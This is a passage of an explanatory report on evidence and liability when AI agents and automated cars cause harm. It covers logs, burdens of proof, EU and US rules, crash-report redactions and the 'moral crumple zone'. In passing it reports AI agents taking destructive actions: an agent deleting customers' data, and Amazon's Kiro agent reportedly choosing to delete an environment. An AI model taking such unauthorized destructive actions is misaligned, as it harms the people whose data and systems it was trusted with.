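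Someone outside the company also needs to hold the log's decryption keys, because the company could lose them or refuse to hand them over. If that happened, an anchored hash could still prove that a record existed, but nobody could rebuild the record from it.

The model's provider may hold a useful copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's records of 708 model calls, and all matched their witness's record exactly. Such a copy covers only what passed between the agent's software and the model, so it would contain the summary the model wrote for W but not what the screen displayed. The provider is also not neutral if the dispute is about its model's behavior.

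The simplest way to protect W would be for the approval server to send W a signed copy of each approval, including the displayed text and the command, at an account outside the company's control. W could then prove what the screen had shown even if the company's log had no entry for it. Similarly, in the Key Largo case, the car's own record of Tesla's confirmation proved that Tesla had received the crash data.

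## When records are missing, withheld or held by one side

A tamper-evident log helps W only if somebody set it up before the deletion. In most disputes nobody did, so a court, regulator or employer has to decide from whatever records exist. The result then depends partly on who has to prove what, and on who could have kept or produced the missing record.

### Who bears the doubt

| Setting | How sure the decision-maker must be | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
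|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | No fixed threshold; the agency states how likely it thinks a cause is | Nobody; the finding can be "undetermined" |
| US civil trial | More likely than not | The side that has to prove the point, usually the plaintiff |
| Criminal trial | Beyond a reasonable doubt | The prosecution |

Suppose the evidence makes it 75 percent likely that the driver, not the car, turned the wheel. A safety investigator can write that the driver "likely" turned it. An injured passenger suing the driver has proved that the driver turned it. If a criminal charge depends on the same fact, the jury should acquit, because a one-in-four chance that the car turned the wheel is a reasonable doubt.

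A finding that depends on several uncertain facts is less likely to be true than any one of them. If two independent facts are each 70 percent likely, the chance that both are true is 49 percent. US civil juries usually apply the "more likely than not" standard to each required fact separately, so a plaintiff could win on an account that is slightly more likely to be false than true. An investigator should give the likelihood of the whole sequence.

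The Philadelphia BlueCruise crash shows how the same evidence can be enough for one purpose but open to challenge when used for another. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter in the driver's serum about three and a half hours after the crash. To estimate her level at the time of the crash, the NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a whole-blood level, then added the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash. The estimate was 0.14 to 0.19, against a legal limit of 0.08. A separate blood sample, which state police had sent for testing, showed 0.078, but nobody had documented when it was taken, so the NTSB gave it little weight.

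A defense lawyer could point out that the sample is just under the limit and challenge the estimate, which assumes that the driver had absorbed all the alcohol before the crash. The NTSB acknowledges that this assumption is less certain for someone who has also used cannabis. But the low end of the estimate is 1.75 times the limit, so only a large error would put the driver under it.

The finding that she had "adequate opportunity" to react is easier to challenge. The road gave a clear view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at her speed and almost eight at the speed limit, but the Genesis ahead of her blocked that view for an unknown part of the time. The finding is sound for a driver at the speed limit, but a criminal jury might reasonably want to know how long the Genesis was in the way before applying it to a car going 71 mph.

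### What a missing record proves

Suppose the other evidence makes it equally likely that W or an agent sent a command, and the company can't produce the agent's log. If companies accidentally lose logs equally often whether the worker or the agent sent the command, the loss isn't evidence either way. But suppose companies fail to produce the log in 40 percent of cases where it would show that the agent sent the command, and in only 10 percent of cases where it would show that the worker did. The failure is then four times as likely if the agent sent the command, which raises the probability that the agent sent it from 50 to 80 percent.

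In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, applies when a party loses electronic data it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavorable to the party that lost them, or end the case, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data. State courts have their own rules.

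The rule covers lost data, and a duty to preserve data doesn't generally require anyone to start recording it. A company that never logged its agent's actions may therefore be in a safer legal position than one that kept a log and carelessly deleted it. That is a poor incentive, and only a separate duty to record can correct it.

### The EU's presumption of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts pressure on whoever holds the data, regardless of motive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, which the EU corrected in May.)

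An injured person would use it as follows:

1. The person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the data in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
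4. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a manufacturer refuses to hand over the log from a car whose automated steering is suspected of causing a crash. The court presumes that the car was defective, but not that the automated steering was on. If the driver might have been steering by hand, the claimant still has to connect the defect to the crash, probably by arguing that proof is excessively difficult and that the automated steering was likely on.

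The directive would not help in the orders_2025 case because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

A manufacturer that lawfully deleted a log may have nothing to disclose, because the disclosure duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by extending the presumption of defect to products that lack legally required logging. For most high-risk AI systems, however, the logging requirement doesn't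 apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. It also found that Finland and Sweden had proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there.

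Germany's Bundestag has since passed the law, in the week of October 8, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave October 8 itself as the date of the vote. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

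In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which could have reached businesses that use AI as well as its makers. It included its own disclosure duty and presumption of causation, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it back. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her answer is weak on proof, because the AI Act regulates companies and gives injured people no claim for damages.

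### German and British rules on who was in control

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which dates from 2017, requires a car with a Level 3 or higher function to store the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. People with a claim arising from the accident can obtain the data from the car's keeper.

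This record matters most to the driver, because German law presumes the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. An entry showing that the system had control is strong evidence for the driver. If the entry is missing, doubt about who had control counts against the driver. Drivers of Level 2 cars don't get this protection, because the duty to keep the record doesn't cover those cars.

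Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. The company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator and commits an offence if it withholds required safety information or gives false information. The driver's immunity ends once they have had time to respond to a request to take over, so an error of a few seconds in the log could decide whether a prosecution is possible. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

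Under a 2018 British law, paying victims depends less on first establishing whether the car was driving itself. The car's insurer compensates them if it was, and ordinary motor insurance covers them if the driver was at fault. The insurer can then claim against the manufacturer, so the dispute over the data is between two companies that can afford experts.

### Access to a car's data

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act lets people other than a car's owner or lessee retrieve data from its event data recorder with the owner's consent or a court's authorization. The Act also allows retrieval for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic-safety research. It doesn't cover data that the car has already sent to its manufacturer, so an owner can control five seconds of speed and braking data while the manufacturer holds the only record of the automation state.

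The NTSB deals with this by making manufacturers parties to its investigations, as it did with Ford. Investigators get help from engineers who understand the product, but a company that expects to be sued also gets an early view of the evidence and a chance to influence how others interpret it. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study of the NTSB's aviation work, warned of this conflict of interest.

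The NTSB's main sanction is to remove a party from an investigation. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because Tesla had published crash information before the agency had checked it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Removal protects the investigation's independence, but it doesn't give investigators another way to decode the data. A legal duty to provide the decoding tools would be better than relying on goodwill.

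### Redactions in the public crash reports

The public has much less access than the NTSB. NHTSA updates its crash-report data every month but leaves out personal details and anything companies claim is confidential, according to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. Companies can make that claim for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the system's approved operating conditions, and the crash narrative.

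Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* shows what can stay hidden when a company withholds records. On May 20, 2026, a Model 3 left a road in Clute, Texas, crashed into a disused pool complex and caught fire, killing the driver. Police initially suspected a medical episode and did not publicly mention automation. Tesla reported to NHTSA that the car was going 104 mph and that its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". It redacted all three fields, as Electrek says it does in 99.9 percent of its reports.

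The entry does not prove Electrek's conclusion that the system was on. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, the system may have switched off well before impact or failed to switch on at all. At a steady 104 mph, a car travels almost nine-tenths of a mile in 30 seconds. NHTSA receives the unredacted report, and police may be able to read the car's event data recorder if it survived the fire, so Electrek may be wrong that only Tesla can reconcile the two accounts.

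In a 2025 court case over the Washington Post's request for the hidden data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. This is a plausible reason for hiding a version number, but a weaker one for hiding the entire account of a crash on a public road, because a company could remove the technical details and leave the rest.

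In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports similarly accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but wants a strong presumption that crash narratives are public. It also objects that companies have to report a crash only after receiving notice of it, which rewards them for not finding out. It proposes requiring any manufacturer that has the technology to monitor its cars to identify crashes. That requirement would have covered Ford in both BlueCruise crashes.

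### Keeping and obtaining an AI agent's records

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will also require organizations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months. Article 21 will let authorities demand access to a provider's logs. Mahale notes that this power and the logging duty have both been postponed to December 2, 2027. He also notes that the Act sets no minimum content for most of these logs, so authorities will have a right to see them, but the provider will usually have decided how detailed they are.

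Article 73, on serious incidents, has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, it covers harm that a high-risk system causes directly or indirectly. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 10 if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

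It isn't clear how much force this has today, because the amendment that delayed the logging duty also delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The European Commission took comments on its draft of the practical guidance until November 7, 2025, and appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that, under the draft, an organization using the system should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours.

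A company whose agent is deleting customers' data can fix the agent immediately without destroying evidence by switching it off, saving the exact model version, prompts, settings and tool versions, and repairing a copy. This is harder if another company hosts the model and updates it without notice, so the contract should require the host to keep the old version available after an incident.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents retain activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request. A provider whose service stores no prompts or outputs can't supply those records. Such services have good uses, because a hospital or law firm may not want a copy of its files on someone else's servers, and hackers can't steal logs that were never kept. But a customer that chooses one should keep its own log.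 If it doesn't, and then blames an employee for something the agent may have done, the doubt should be resolved in the employee's favor, since only the employer could have kept the record.

### Outside assessors and an independent investigator

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

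Assessors who already know a company's systems could start work quickly after an incident. But their access comes from agreements with the companies, and an assessor whose agreement covers only model testing may have no right to see a customer's session logs. Redactions could also remove the detail that identifies who or what acted. Reports should at least state where a redaction affects a conclusion.

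Some researchers want a public body to investigate incidents. In the 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the US National Transportation Safety Board. Such a body could compel companies to produce records, compare incidents across developers, and publish findings without having to assign blame.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, had no power to compel evidence, but its 2024 report on Chinese hackers' theft of government email still sharply criticized Microsoft. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained a crucial signing key. The company had said earlier that its log-retention policies left it without specific evidence of the key's theft. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another hacking campaign.

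An AI investigator would therefore need the power to order preservation immediately, guaranteed funding, and protection from dismissal during an inquiry. It would also need a narrow trigger, given the tens of thousands of security incidents mentioned earlier. Opponents can fairly say that it would compete for scarce experts and duplicate the work of existing regulators. It could limit both problems by investigating only deaths, major outages and incidents that crossed company boundaries. The case for such a body is strong when the developer is both a possible cause of the incident and the main holder of the evidence.

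### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one with limited control over what happened. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected.

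The outcomes of the incidents described earlier support only part of her argument:

| Incident | Consequences for individuals | Consequences for the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Criminal charge; first in the NTSB's list of causes | Ford's design listed as a contributing factor |
| Katy | Manslaughter charge | NTSB still investigating in July |
| Key Largo | Two-thirds of the fault | One-third of the fault and all the punitive damages |
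| USS *John S. McCain* | Captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty | Navy's lack of oversight named as the probable cause |
| Cruise | No remote worker blamed for the dragging | Fines and suspended permits |

Criminal law comes closest to her description. In these cases, prosecutors charged individuals over the deaths, while Cruise's criminal fine was for a false report, not the injury. Safety investigators and the Key Largo jury divided responsibility more widely. These cases are prominent and may have been investigated more thoroughly than most, so they can't show how often blame falls on one person.

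Elish's moral crumple zone argument applies when a person is blamed out of proportion to the control they had. A criminal charge alone doesn't show that. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was going about 27 mph over the limit, both of which she could control. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage is a better example. The company called it "user error", although the agent had reportedly chosen to delete the environment, and Amazon had let engineers make such changes without a second approval.

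Missing records make this kind of blame more likely. A person can be identified automatically from being in the driver's seat or logged in, but the machine's part appears only if somebody chose to record it. If W's employer has only the database entry, W is the only possible culprit it shows.
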